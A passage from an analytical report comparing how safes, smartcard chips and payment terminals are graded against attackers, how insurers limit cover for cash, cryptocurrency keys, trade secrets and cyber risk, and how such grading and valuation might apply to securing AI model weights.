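With invented figures of €200,000 for F, €500 for E and €2,000 for V, the thief must attack at least 134 devices to make a profit. As N grows, the cost per device approaches E. If thieves can get hold of many devices, the limit on the value in each one should therefore depend mainly on E, the cost of repeating the attack.

If every card of a type contains the same master key, an attacker who extracts the key while working out the attack does not need to repeat the attack, and ENISA's rules give no points for a repeat. Model weights are similar, because an attacker needs to steal only one copy.

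The split also allows a chip's score to fall over time. When someone invents a new type of attack, the work of developing it earns points only until a date the certification body sets. After that, evaluators treat the technique as common knowledge, and the same chip may score lower at its next evaluation.

### Minimum points for payment terminals

The smartcard method adds the points for the two phases, so a chip can earn a High rating with 25 points for finding an attack and only 6 for repeating it. The card industry prevents this for payment terminals by setting a minimum for repetition as well as for the total. The figures below are from version 6.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022).

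| What the attacker tries to do | Minimum total | Minimum for repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Extract keys that protect PINs | 35 | 15 |
| Extract keys that protect card data | 26 | 13 |
| Hide a bug in a PIN keypad | 26 | 13 |
| Work out a PIN from sound, power use or similar signals | 26 | 13 |
| Tamper with an ordinary chip card reader | 20 | 10 |
| Change the screen prompts to trick customers into revealing a PIN | 18 | 9 |
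| Get at magnetic-stripe or contactless data as it enters | 16 | 8 |

The Council defines its points in a separate document, so its 35 points cannot be compared directly with the 31 that a smartcard chip needs for a High rating.

The Council announced version 7.0 in *Just Published* (Malone, 2025). It replaced version 6.2 in May 2025 and changed 59 requirements, so a manufacturer applying now has to check the minimums in the new text. One change allows keys that the terminal does not erase when someone tampers with it, provided that extracting them destroys the processor that uses them and that they cannot unlock earlier data.

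Version 6.1 otherwise requires a terminal to stop working and delete its sensitive data as soon as it detects a break-in. Unlike the dye in German cash machines, this defence adds to the score, because an attacker needs time, skill and equipment to disable it.

### The two scores side by side

| Difficulty for the attacker | EN 1143-1 | Smartcard method |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes of tool work, multiplied by a coefficient | Bands of time, at most 16 points |
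| Getting tools and knowing how to use them | Basic value | Equipment and expertise |
| Inside information | No RU | Knowledge and special test samples |
| Number of units needed | No RU | At most 9 points |
| Risk of detection | Tool coefficient | No points of its own |

In the smartcard method, equipment and expertise together correspond to the basic value used in rating safes. The basic value also covers the difficulty of carrying a tool to the site, which the smartcard method can ignore because the thief takes the card to the tools. When an attack on a safe uses several tools, the highest tool coefficient applies to the whole attack. Similarly, the most demanding type of equipment normally sets the points for the whole attack on a chip.

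The smartcard table has no equivalent of the tool coefficient. ENISA assumes that the attacker obtains the chips and can study them without a time limit. The table adds no extra points for a laser that would attract attention in public, because the attacker can use it in a private laboratory.

Detection still matters in a few places. Critical+ information gets nine points partly because extracting it from the developer would take so long that someone would probably notice. ENISA also gives the example of a card that contains only its own keys, where an attack that takes a week is not practical if the bank blocks the card within days of its loss. If the card contains keys for the whole system, blocking it does not help, and an attack could be worthwhile even after a year. Detection therefore matters here as a time limit on the attack, whereas the tool coefficient adds points for every minute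 a tool is used.

The smartcard guidance replaces the general manual's "window of opportunity" factor with the number of chips an attacker needs. Window of opportunity is closer to what a burglar faces, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) includes it among the factors for larger devices with a protective housing.

The scales also differ in how scores rise with effort, which matters for setting limits. Doubling the tool time nearly doubles the RU if basic values are small, but attack points rise much more slowly than effort. Repeating an attack in six days scores 4 points for time, and taking 25 days scores 6. Moving from a €10,000 instrument to one costing more than €200,000 adds only 4 points in each phase. A chip that scores 30 is therefore harder to attack than one that scores 15, but we can't conclude from the scores that it is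 twice as hard.

### Would two evaluators agree?

The largest part of a safe's test score comes from timing the attack. Chip evaluators rely more on judgement. They often estimate the effort of repeating an attack instead of repeating it, and for long attacks they may extrapolate from partial results. ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new chip, and an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking it.

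ENISA acknowledges that the line between types of equipment is not always clear, and leaves doubtful cases of expertise to the laboratory. If one evaluator thinks both phases need an expert and another thinks a proficient attacker could manage them, their totals differ by 5 points. That can change the rating, since the whole Enhanced-Basic band covers only 4 points. The price guide reduces disputes about equipment, but it makes the total sensitive to small price differences near a threshold. An instrument used in both phases adds 4 more points at €205,000 than at €195,000.

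The laboratory must justify the points it assigns in the evaluation report, and the developer can challenge them before certification. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides. This process should catch careless scoring, although the developer has an interest in arguing that an attack is harder than it looks.

The industry initiative behind the smartcard table aimed, among other things, to make results comparable, according to slides by CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory. *Inter-CESTI* (2020) describes an exercise in which the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI had ten licensed laboratories test the same product, an open-source hardware device called WooKey that the agency had developed.

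ANSSI gave the software laboratories mostly hardware tests and the hardware laboratories more software tests. This was a demanding check of skill, but it doesn't show well how far their scores would normally differ. A laboratory might miss a flaw because the work was unfamiliar, even if it would agree with the others about the points once it found the flaw. The exercise also explored a new area for France's national certificate, not for Common Criteria. Measuring agreement on points alone would require evaluators to independently score the same written description of an attack.

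### Certified chips that researchers broke

Attacks that no evaluator finds are a larger source of error, because they never receive a score. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes one in Infineon chips. The time the chip took for one calculation depended slightly on secret values, and Roche could detect this from its electromagnetic emissions. He used the leak to extract the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites. With that key, an attacker could clone the device.

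According to NinjaLab, where Roche works, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. Roche's slides on the attack, *EUCLEAK*, break this down into 18 chips with 77 certification reports, plus 27 maintenance reports, which cover changes to already certified products.

Those 80 evaluations were not independent chances to find the flaw, because manufacturers have the same chip certified again and again. One Infineon certificate from 2025, shown in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, appears from its number to be the sixth version. Evaluators presumably built on earlier work and looked hardest at what had changed. A mistake in an early evaluation could therefore carry over into many later ones, just as a weak joint would affect every safe built to the same design.

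Roche began with a different product, a programmable card with a similar Infineon chip, and used it to work out how the chip produced its signatures. ENISA's current guidance covers this shortcut by requiring evaluators to reduce the points for a protected test sample if a "sibling product" on sale gives an attacker the same help. If the product is easy to buy but its usefulness for this purpose isn't publicly known, the sample is worth 2 points instead of as many as 9.

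The attack does not prove that the affected chips deserved a lower rating. A chip with a High rating can still be open to attacks that score 31 points or more, and heise online's *EUCLEAK* notes that this one needs physical access, expensive equipment, customised software and technical skill. The attack was still not trivial to repeat after publication. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that the security firm NCC Group was asked in late 2024 to duplicate it, and calls the work "particularly crafty". But for 14 years the ratings were based on analyses that had missed the flaw, so they were less well founded than they appeared.

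Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which certifies Infineon chips, responded by looking at the affected products individually. Its spokesperson told heise online that updates could fix some of them, while others might need risk management. An owner who cannot update a device therefore has to decide whether it is still good enough for its purpose. British insurers faced a similar question about safes with doubtful grades, but they could mark the safes down a grade or two.

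NinjaLab had already broken another certified chip in 2021. According to Roche's *EUCLEAK* slides, the company extracted a key from NXP's P5x chips and could clone Google's Titan security key. The chips were old and had last been certified in 2015. The Titan key was still in use six years later, when attackers had better methods than the evaluators had known about.

Certificates below the top level do not show how a product would perform against stronger attackers. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators are not expected to test attacks that need a higher attack potential than the certified level, so a chip certified against Basic attackers might resist much stronger ones or fail against them at once.

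### Points and money

The only monetary figures in the smartcard tables are the price bands for equipment, which correspond to the attacker's costs in the burglar's calculation for safes. The value of what the key protects does not affect the score, and a High rating has no insured limit attached.

PCI's minimums come closer to reflecting the value of what is protected. The Council requires 9 more points for PIN keys than for card-data keys, and 10 more for card-data keys than for the least protected data in the table. It says it weighs the benefit of each requirement against an acceptable cost of designing and making the terminal. An insurer limits the contents of a safe according to its grade, whereas the Council sets the resistance required according to the type of secret. The same minimum applies to a terminal in a kiosk and one in a jeweller's shop, however much money passes through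 them.

An insurer that wanted to turn attack points into a limit could not use a fixed sum per point, because the points rise much more slowly than the attacker's costs. It could instead set a separate sum for each rating, as insurers do for safe grades. It would also have to allow for many losses at once, because a flaw like the one in Infineon's chips affects every device that contains it, whereas a burglar who opens one safe leaves the others locked. A limit for each device would therefore do little to contain the insurer's total loss unless the insurer also limited how many devices of one type it covered.

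## Insurance and grading for stored secrets

Stored information is harder to insure than cash. When cash is stolen from a safe, the owner can see that it is missing, and its face value determines the size of the claim. A thief can copy information and leave the original in place, and people often disagree about what the information is worth.

### Malaysia's grades for secret papers

The Department of Standards Malaysia's edition of EN 1143-1 includes recommendations from the government's security office on where officials should keep secret papers. The recommendations match resistance grades to four classes of secrecy.

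| Class | Harm if someone exposes the paper | Safe grade | Locks (EN 1300 class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Lower than for the other classes | 0 or I | One, A or B |
| Confidential | Embarrassment, or some benefit to a foreign power | II or III | One, A or B |
| Secret | Extensive damage to national interests | IV or V recommended | Two, C |
| Top Secret | Enormous damage to national interests | V to VII recommended, VIII to X most recommended | Two, C |

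Classification levels such as Secret determine the grade of safe required, as cash value does for an insurer, but they don't limit how many files the safe may hold. A shopkeeper who doubles the cash in a safe may need a higher grade, while an official can double the number of Secret files without needing one, even though a burglar would gain more from them.

At grades IV and V, the two class C locks exceed the European standard, which requires only class B. The security office does not explain the difference, but stricter locks make sense for documents. A hole cut in the door reveals a burglary, but if someone opens the lock quietly, photographs a file and puts it back, the owner may never find out.

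The recommendations are loose in places. A second table accepts grade IV for Top Secret papers. The storage rules also let officials keep Secret papers in a strong steel cabinet with a locking bar, and let an officer working on a Top Secret paper keep it in a filing cabinet during the day.

No insurer has a stake in these grades. The Malaysian state bears the loss itself, so nobody has had to put a ringgit value on a Secret file. Private owners have to value their documents themselves.

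### Cryptocurrency keys in vaults

A cryptocurrency private key is a long number that authorises transfers of the coins linked to it, so whoever has the key can spend them. Insurers and owners can value the key on any day by looking up the market price of the coins.

Insurers and policyholders can disagree about whether stolen cryptocurrency counts as money or property. Palley (2019), a lawyer at Anderson Kill, discusses *Kimmelman v. Wayne Insurance*, at the time the only case on cryptocurrency theft under an ordinary policy. A homeowner claimed $16,000 for stolen bitcoins. The insurer treated them as money and paid $200, the policy's limit for money, but the Ohio court held that they were property.

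Specialised cover for keys comes from the specie market, which insures valuables such as gold, cash and art against physical loss or damage. According to Howden's *General Specie insurance*, a broker's guide, this market covers safe deposit boxes, cash machines and cash in transit. It also covers cryptocurrency custodians who keep clients' keys in cold storage, meaning on devices or paper with no network connection. The custodian can claim if staff or outsiders steal the keys, or if an accident destroys them.

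The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reports that James Croome, an underwriter at Arch, likens a private key to some extent to a valuable collectible. The comparison works for destruction but less well for theft, because a custodian may still have its key after a thief has copied it, while a gallery can see that a painting has gone. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Five things all underwriters should know about cryptocurrency* lists the difference between copies and physical assets among the points underwriters need to understand.

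A custodian who keeps three copies of a cryptocurrency key in three vaults can lose two copies to fire without losing any coins. But a thief needs only one copy, so each extra vault raises the risk of theft while lowering the risk of destruction. Custodians can reduce this conflict by requiring more than one key to move the coins.

The published limits vary widely:

- **Blue Vault:** this scheme, launched in 2019 and backed by underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, offers up to $150 million. According to Insurance Journal (2019), it covers theft by insiders and outsiders, including employees who act together, and physical damage to keys.
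- **Coincover:** a policy from the Lloyd's syndicate Atrium covers coins in hot storage, where the keys are on a connected computer. Lloyd's (2020) gives limits from as little as £1,000.

Specie insurers reach these limits by sharing each risk among many underwriters, not by using the scales for graded safes. The ceiling is the market's capacity, the most that underwriters will together cover on one risk. Marsh, the broker that offers Blue Vault, puts this capacity at up to $3 billion for traditional valuables. By comparison, the highest limit that VdS recommends for a bank strongroom, at grade XIII and with an alarm, is €10 million, less than a tenth of Blue Vault's.

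Insurers care most about whether the keys are offline. Barlyn and Irrera (2018) reported for Reuters that most insurers in 2018 avoided hot storage because of hacking. An Aon broker told S&P Global that by 2022 insurers could offer about $900 million per risk for cold storage and $75 million for hot or partly connected storage. This twelvefold difference may partly reflect that the two kinds of cover come from different parts of the market.

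The vault has to be one that specie insurers accept. Marsh describes the insured vaults as the kind the market has covered for decades for storing gold and diamonds. Insurance Journal's report on Blue Vault also treats key generation as a critical risk. If someone copies the key while the custodian is creating it, even a perfect vault can't keep it secret.

A fixed insurance limit can become too low when the contents of a vault rise in value. Suppose a custodian insures 2,000 bitcoins for $150 million when each is worth $75,000. If the price rises to $100,000, the coins are worth $200 million and a quarter of their value is uninsured. Atrium's policy avoids this with a limit that follows the price. That suits the owner, but a cash rating bases the insured sum on the safe's protection, whereas under this policy the sum can double while the protection stays the same.

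Specie insurance generally does not cover attacks through a network. According to Insurance Day, cyber policies usually cover hacking, and specie policies cover theft or destruction in cold storage. A custodian with only specie cover has to show that the loss came from the vault.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency Ether from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The coins were in cold storage, and several people had to approve any transfer. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

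The thieves broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to manage the wallet, and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. By approving what looked like a routine transfer, the staff gave control of the wallet to the thieves, who had not taken the keys.

A specie policy for the theft or destruction of keys would probably not have covered this loss, because no key was stolen or destroyed. A cyber or crime policy might have, depending on its wording. The thieves tricked people who had authorised access instead of breaking in, and the EN 1143-1 safe test does not measure resistance to that either.

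The amount would have been a problem even if the route had been insured. It was ten times Blue Vault's limit and well above the $900 million that the market could offer for one cold-storage risk in 2022.

One theft cannot show which route most attackers take. The vaults may have been so strong that the thieves looked for another way in. If so, the protection worked as intended, but the insurer's limit is a poor guide to how much the owner could lose. An exchange also has to move coins to serve its customers, so its cold storage is connected to the outside world at least through the people and software that approve transfers. Underwriters who prefer offline keys have good reason to, but the advantage is smaller for an exchange than for an investor who leaves the coins alone for years.

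### Trade secrets

A trade secret, such as a formula or a manufacturing process, has no market price because selling it openly would end its secrecy. The owner and the insurer have to estimate its value before a loss, and the usual methods can produce very different estimates.

A hypothetical process cost €3 million to develop and earns its owner an extra €2 million a year. A competitor might pay €5 million for a licence. If the advantage lasts eight years, the future earnings are worth about €10.7 million today at a discount rate of 10%. If a rival would have found the same process independently after four years, they are worth only about €6.3 million. The owner could therefore justify an insured sum of €3 million or one of about €10.7 million.

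An insurer and an owner can avoid an argument after a theft by agreeing on the sum in advance, as insurers often do for works of art. However, an owner who is paid for a copied secret still has the secret and can go on using it, whereas an insurer that pays for a stolen painting normally acquires the right to the painting if the police find it. If the agreed value of the secret is too high, a theft could leave the owner better off.

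Proving the theft is also difficult. The original is still in place, and the first sign may be a competitor's product that works suspiciously well. The competitor may have developed it independently or reverse-engineered a product it bought, and both are generally lawful. The owner needs evidence of copying, such as computer logs that show a departing employee downloading the files. In the United States and the EU, the law protects a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. An owner with poor security may therefore lose the legal claim against the thief, and the insurer can use the same standard to judge whether the owner was careless.

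Insurers can choose a trigger that is easier to prove, such as a court judgment against the thief. They would then pay years later, or perhaps never if the thief is abroad or unknown. A policy that pays on forensic evidence alone is more useful to the owner but easier to abuse.

Ordinary cyber policies commonly exclude the lost value of the owner's own secrets. Under a trade-secret policy, the insurer and the owner have no market price or tested grade to refer to, so they have to negotiate the limit from the owner's estimate of the secret's value. The insurer has good reason to agree to a limit well below that estimate, so that the owner bears part of any loss and still has a reason to guard the secret.

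### Schneier's forecast

Cyber insurance is the largest experiment in making insurers responsible for the security of information. In *The Insurance Takeover*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2001) argued that businesses fit burglar alarms to cut their insurance rates and would soon choose firewalls and operating systems for the same reason. He expected insurers to set premiums from a list of the products each customer used. Makers of insecure software would then lose sales, because a finance director could halve the premium by replacing their products.

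Schneier answered the objection that nobody could calculate such premiums by pointing out that insurers already covered satellite launches and a wine critic's palate. He repeated the argument a month later in *Insurance and the Computer Industry*, the version that later researchers cite.

In April, however, he rejected giving networks a rating like a safe's. His example in *Cyber Underwriters Lab?* was the American TL-15 mark, which means that a safe should withstand 15 minutes of work by a burglar with safecracking tools. Several of his reasons are directly relevant to grading a store of secrets.

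New attacks on networks appear so often, he wrote, that a rating could be out of date within weeks, while safecracking tools "don't change much". Trials of newer cutting tools before the 2019 revision showed that he understated how much safecracking tools change. But the newer tools had taken years to improve, so an insurer had time to react at the next renewal.

He also pointed out that once someone publishes an attack on software, repeating it takes almost no effort. A server rated 10 in the morning might merit only a 1 by evening. Smartcard evaluations partly address this by scoring finding and repeating an attack separately, but the scores cannot cover an attack that evaluators miss, as happened with Infineon's chips.

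His remaining objections were about cost and use. Testing a large program would cost millions of dollars, and an update would mean repeating the tests. Secure components can fail when combined, and most firewall problems came from how people set them up. Setup also matters for safes, so insurers impose conditions on anchoring and keys, but a network's protection depends much more on it.

Schneier expected insurers to drive network security first and independent testing to follow. Cyber insurers would therefore have to manage for a while without the tested grades that safe insurers rely on.

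### What cyber insurers did

Nearly two decades later, Woods and Moore compared such predictions with the evidence in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* (2020). They interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's market and drew on studies of application forms, claims and American regulatory filings. They concluded that cyber insurance was "a weak form of governance".

Insurers assessed their customers' security, but often superficially. One study found that 45% of the pricing formulas in the American filings ignored information security. Large customers could answer questions on a group telephone call instead of filling in the application form, and some questions went unanswered. Discounts for good security were small. One underwriter said that keeping good logs would not earn a customer a 10% discount.

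Contracts rarely required basic precautions once the policy had started. Woods and Moore found one prominent exception: Columbia Casualty refused to cover Cottage Health System, an American hospital group. The insurer said the group had used default settings and software too old to receive security updates, despite claiming otherwise in its application. People in the industry widely thought the customer should have negotiated these requirements out of the contract.

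Woods and Moore blame competition for much of this. Brokers send customers to the insurers that ask the fewest questions, so a strict insurer loses business. The PCI Security Standards Council avoids that problem because all the card networks enforce its rules, and a merchant that refuses them cannot take cards. Woods and Moore think a similar agreement among insurers would probably break competition law. Insurers of safes in Germany and Britain avoid the legal problem by sharing non-binding lists of recommended limits. Such a list needs a common grade, which cyber insurers don't have.

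Schneier later linked to the study on his website and called it a "good paper", in *On Cybersecurity Insurance*.

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a company's data and demand payment, then changed the market. By 2021 these claims had led some insurers to pay out more than they collected. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) treats this as the third phase of cyber insurance, after early experiments and a period concerned mainly with data breaches. Insurers raised premiums and began to refuse customers without basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The losses therefore had some of the effect that Schneier had expected from premium discounts.

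Newer evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, cite a survey in which 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer would approve them, and another in which 76% had invested more in security to apply. A security vendor ran each survey, and the report's publisher, the Geneva Association, is an association of insurers. The figures also show only that companies spent money, which may not have stopped any attacks.

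Claims data is better evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares the loss ratios of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, meaning the share of premiums spent on claims. The best quarter of insurers consistently had ratios more than 20% below the market's. According to the paper, accurate pricing alone cannot explain this gap, which it attributes partly to required controls and advice, and partly to careful selection of customers. An insurer that accepts only secure companies will have few claims without making anyone more secure, and loss ratios cannot separate this effect from that of the controls and advice.

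Pain and Romanosky see more benefit in cyber insurance than Woods and Moore did, but even they say that insurers still struggle to tell good risks from bad ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) found that most policies encouraged customers to manage the consequences of a breach instead of preventing it.

A higher limit on cover can be a much stronger incentive to improve security than a lower premium. Pain and Romanosky give the example of a company that could save $10,000 a year on its premium by spending $100,000 on security, so the saving alone would take ten years to repay the cost. By contrast, a British shopkeeper who pays £366 more for a grade V safe gains £40,000 in cover. However, an insurer can offer a higher limit only if it trusts how the security is measured.

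One large American insurer has tried something similar. If a customer leaves a known software flaw unpatched for more than 45 days, the customer bears part of any resulting loss, and that share grows in steps until a year has passed. Cover therefore falls as the protection ages, whereas no insurer of safes reduces cover because a grade III certificate is old. The scheme works only for flaws that are already public.

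### State-backed attacks and AI

A cyber insurer may also refuse a claim because of who the attacker was. According to Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023), Lloyd's told its underwriters that from 31 March 2023 all standalone cyber policies must exclude losses from state-backed attacks, unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise. Insurers outside Lloyd's did not have to follow the rule, although Munich Re, one of the largest, supported it.

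Apart from war, the minimum exclusion in the Lloyd's bulletin applies only to state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. Secretly copying one company's files would not obviously meet that test, so such a theft by a state may still be insured unless the insurer has chosen a broader exclusion.

Some Lloyd's syndicates complained that the rules put them at a disadvantage. DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) explains that, in a second bulletin in 2024, Lloyd's kept the requirements and the seven types of clause it had introduced in phases from October 2023. But Lloyd's banned the seventh type for new and renewed policies from July 2024 because its wording was not clear enough. From 2025, insurers that wanted to cover state-backed attacks during a conventional war would have to sell that cover separately.

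The exclusion is hard to apply even with clear wording. King & Wood Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions for "state backed cyber-attack"*, a law firm's note, expects disputes over whether a state was responsible. If no government names the attacker, the insurer has to prove that a state was behind the attack. The FBI named North Korea within a week of the Bybit theft, but governments often take far longer or say nothing, so the customer may not know for months whether the loss is insured.

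A safe insurer has no such difficulty, because it pays for a forced entry whether the burglar was a teenager or a professional gang. It can afford to because few burglars could defeat a high-grade safe. A state intelligence service could probably open any safe on the European scale. It has little interest in a jeweller's stock, but it may well want the secrets that a company most wants to insure.

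From January 2026, American insurers could add standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to exclude claims over generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had written a broader exclusion for other business policies, including those that protect directors and professional advisers.

These exclusions concern liability, the money a company owes to people it has harmed, and do not directly affect an owner's own loss when someone steals a secret. They could matter later if the thief uses a stolen AI system to hurt someone and the victim sues the company that built it. The company's liability policy might then exclude the claim because AI caused the harm, and its cyber policy might cover only the cost of dealing with the break-in.

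### Value, proof and the thief

To state a meaningful limit, an insurer needs a value that both sides accept, a loss the owner can prove, and some idea of who might steal the contents. The products differ in how they meet these conditions.

| Cover | Value | Proof of loss | Expected thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in a graded safe | Face value | Signs of force, and records of the cash held | Burglar with ordinary or professional tools |
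| Keys in a vault | Market price of the coins | Transfer on a public ledger, plus evidence of how the thief got the key | Thief with physical access, including staff |
| Trade secret | Estimate agreed in advance | Evidence of copying | Often an employee or competitor |
| Cyber policy | Cost of the response and other listed losses | Invoices and accounts | Criminals, and states below the threshold for exclusion |

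Cyber insurers have largely avoided having to value secrets by insuring the bills that follow an incident instead. Pain and Romanosky report that about 52% of claims spending goes on crisis costs such as lawyers, investigators and public relations. A law firm's invoice is easy to check, unlike the value of a stolen customer list. The limit on a cyber policy is therefore a poor guide to what the stolen information was worth.

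Contracts can also reduce what a policyholder has to prove. Some cyber insurers sell parametric policies, which pay a set sum when a defined event occurs, without calculating the actual loss. Woods and Wolff call this a niche market. For a stored secret, the event would have to be one that both sides can observe, such as a recorded alarm or the appearance of the data for sale, so the policy would not pay out if the secret were copied without detection.

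Policy wording cannot determine who the thief will be. An insurer that is unsure whether a state might attack can only charge for the risk, lower the limit or exclude it, and if it excludes the risk, the owner bears the loss. The European safe test helps with ordinary burglars because it fixes the tools and the size of the team, so insurers know roughly what attacker a grade III safe should stop. A grade for a store of secrets would need to specify the attacker just as clearly before anyone could attach an insured sum to it.

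## A value limit for AI model weights

To limit the value kept in a weight store, an insurer would need to grade the store and set a maximum value for each grade. No insurer or regulator seems to run such a scheme. The best-known security frameworks for AI developers do not propose one either, and none of them combines a test attack, a score and a limit on value, as EN 1143-1 and the insurers' lists do for safes. Anyone who wants a table of limits has to assemble it from parts that researchers and developers made for other purposes.

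### Security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, which are the closest thing to a set of grades for weight stores. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that a weight store should be able to stop. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the figures for the staff, time and money that each class can spend on one operation.

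| Level | Attackers it should stop | Staff and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion |

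Insiders have far less money and skill than the syndicates in the same class, but they already have access. RAND groups the two because defending against either costs about the same.

The budgets rise a million-fold from SL1 to SL5, while the score for complete access rises only 150-fold from a grade 0 safe to a grade XIII strongroom.

A security level is weaker evidence than a resistance grade because assigning one does not require a test attack. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. It then listed the protective measures each level probably requires. The experts agreed more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so the levels that matter most for a valuable model are the least certain. RAND says its lists of measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

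At SL3, RAND calls for something like the test of a safe, in which the owner hires an elite outside team to attack the system. The team should have access to the design and the code, just as a safe laboratory has the maker's drawings. But RAND does not define a score for the team to record or a pass mark.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) for the SL5 Task Force, begins to turn the highest level into detailed requirements. The task force is a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers and wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connection.

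In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether private employers can vet staff well enough without government help. They add that makers of AI chips leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against. If an insurer demanded SL5 today, no developer could simply buy it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques that developers use to build better models. A researcher can reveal one in a short conversation. A limit on the value in a weight store would therefore cover only some of what a developer could lose.

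The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, takes a looser approach. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the Code and a Californian law.

### Required security by capability

Some developers already tie a model's protection to what it can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. The numbers refer to RAND's levels, except for 2+, which Google added. Level 2+ is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals.

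| Dangerous capability | Level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with limited resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 2+ | Theft could be very damaging, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal like a crime syndicate |
| Greatly helps with cyberattacks | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defences can respond to a theft |
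| Manipulates beliefs on a large scale | 2+ | The harm spreads more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Substantially speeds up AI research | 3 | A thief could move on to stronger models, but would need more than the weights |
| Fully automates AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more powerful systems |

Google weighs each level against how much it would slow innovation. An insurer makes a similar judgment when it accepts a grade III safe for £35,000 in cash instead of insisting on grade X, but the insurer pays the claim if it has judged badly. If someone misuses a stolen model, most of the harm falls on people outside the company that developed it.

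Google also allows itself to accept weaker security if other developers protect similar models no better, or if it judges that publishing the weights would do more good than harm. The first exception makes some sense for public harm, since a theft adds little danger if criminals can already get an equally capable model elsewhere. An insurer, by contrast, would not raise a shop's cash limit because the shop next door stores its cash less securely.

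Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, and for models that automate AI research.

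Anthropic says it cannot commit to these industry-wide recommendations on its own. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, SL4 used to be part of a firmer promise. The company also dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not provide the required protection, though GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection.

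OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that OpenAI should state which attackers it plans to withstand and which it does not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026.

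These frameworks resemble the Malaysian rules for secret papers more than a cash rating. A model's most dangerous capability determines the minimum protection, but a developer can keep any number of copies at that level, whatever they are worth.

### What the weights are worth

The simplest way to value a set of weights is by the cost of training the model. RAND cites $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Training cost is easy to check against invoices, but it measures what a thief saves by copying the weights. The developer still has the weights after they are copied, and would lose the training cost only if every copy were destroyed, which backups make unlikely.

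As a model ages, its original training cost also overstates what a thief would save by stealing it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, and if computing prices stayed constant, a model that cost $200 million to train would cost about $25 million to match two years later.

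A second way to value the weights is to estimate the profit the owner would lose if a competitor got the same model. This value falls even faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months.

Suppose a model earns $200 million a month in profit, and a thief who sells access to a copy takes a quarter of that profit until open models catch up, four months after release. A theft on the day of release would cost the owner $200 million, while a theft three months later would cost $50 million. An insured sum fixed at the start of the year would soon be far too high.

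The estimate is less useful when the thief is a state that wants the model for its own purposes and never sells it, because the owner might then lose no sales. It also works badly for models that a developer uses only internally. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of leading models to come increasingly from automated research inside the company, and an insurer has no customer price with which to value that research.

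The third way is to estimate the harm to other people. A thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. If a disaster on that scale would cost $10 trillion, and the theft of one model raises its probability by one in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 billion. Nobody can measure such a probability, and an estimate ten times higher or lower would be just as easy to defend.

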